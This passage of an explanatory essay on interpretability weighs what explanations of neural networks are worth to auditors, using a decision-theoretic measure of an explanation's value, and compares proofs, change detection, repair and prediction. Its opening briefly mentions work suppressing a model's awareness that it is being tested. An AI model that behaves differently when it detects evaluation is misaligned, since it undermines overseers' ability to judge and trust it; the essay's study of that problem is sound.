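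The pragmatic approach is better supported for problems researchers have today, since it has produced a useful result in a commercial model. But it still requires some understanding. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to verify whether a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of a test or from a side effect of the intervention. Anyone who wants to rely on the 8% figure has to settle this, which requires knowing something about what the subtracted direction does.

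### What an explanation is worth to a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to measure an explanation's usefulness without first defining understanding. The method is to choose a decision, score each possible outcome, and measure how much the explanation improves the average score.

Suppose an auditor must decide whether to release a network. Releasing a safe network scores 1, releasing an unsafe one scores 0, and holding any network back scores 0.5. If 60% of networks are safe and the auditor knows nothing else, releasing all of them is best and scores 0.6 on average. An auditor who could always tell which were safe would release only those and average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. So a description of these networks can raise the auditor's average score by at most 0.2.

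Guo and colleagues call this maximum the *theoretic value*. They also ask how much of it people already obtain without the explanation. If auditors who see only test results score 0.7, a description can add at most 0.1. An experiment can measure what the description actually adds. If auditors who receive it score 0.75, its *behavioural value* is 0.05. This value can be negative, as it might have been for the people who saw the apartment-price formula and became worse at correcting its mistake. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding explanations didn't significantly improve the decisions.

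They also prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation calculated from information the reasoner already has. The same argument applies to the formula for neuron 7. It follows from the weights, so a reasoner with unlimited ability could work it out without being told. The formula is valuable only because people's abilities are limited, and its value depends on who receives it.

The method works well for exposing explanations that people like but don't benefit from. But someone has to specify the decision, the scores and the probabilities beforehand, and needs cases with known answers. Guo and colleagues can extend the calculation to a whole class of decisions, but they still need data on the situations in which people will make those decisions. Understanding a network may also help with a problem nobody had thought of, and that part of its value is very hard to include in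 the calculation.

### What each use requires

An auditor who needs a guarantee that a network's error rate stays below some limit can rely on a proof without understanding the network, as with the compact proofs for networks that pick the largest number. The auditor still has to understand the limit, the range of inputs it covers and the proof's assumptions. If no useful proof exists, a mechanistic estimate may be the best alternative, but it doesn't guarantee anything.

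Detecting a change requires even less. An auditor could record neuron 9's values on the same 10,000 inputs before and after an update, and investigate if they differ. This works even if nobody can describe the feature, as long as someone can locate it. The comparison won't show whether a change is harmful, and it could miss changes in the network's behavior that don't affect neuron 9.

To repair a fault, an engineer needs to know which part of the network causes it and what else that part does. A formula for one neuron's value isn't enough for this. A partial account of the mechanism may be enough if the engineer can test the repair thoroughly, but an engineer who doesn't know why the repair works should test it again whenever the network or its inputs change.

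Judging how a network will behave in a new situation is the hardest task to do without understanding it. A proof covers only the inputs it specifies, and past success is most informative about similar cases. OpenAI's researchers predicted their sparse model's mistakes on very long lists because they knew how it handled brackets. An AI interpreter might make the same prediction, but the auditor would have to decide whether to trust it in an unfamiliar case. If neither a person nor a well-tested interpreter can make such predictions, the safest choice is to limit the network to the kinds of input the proof or tests cover.
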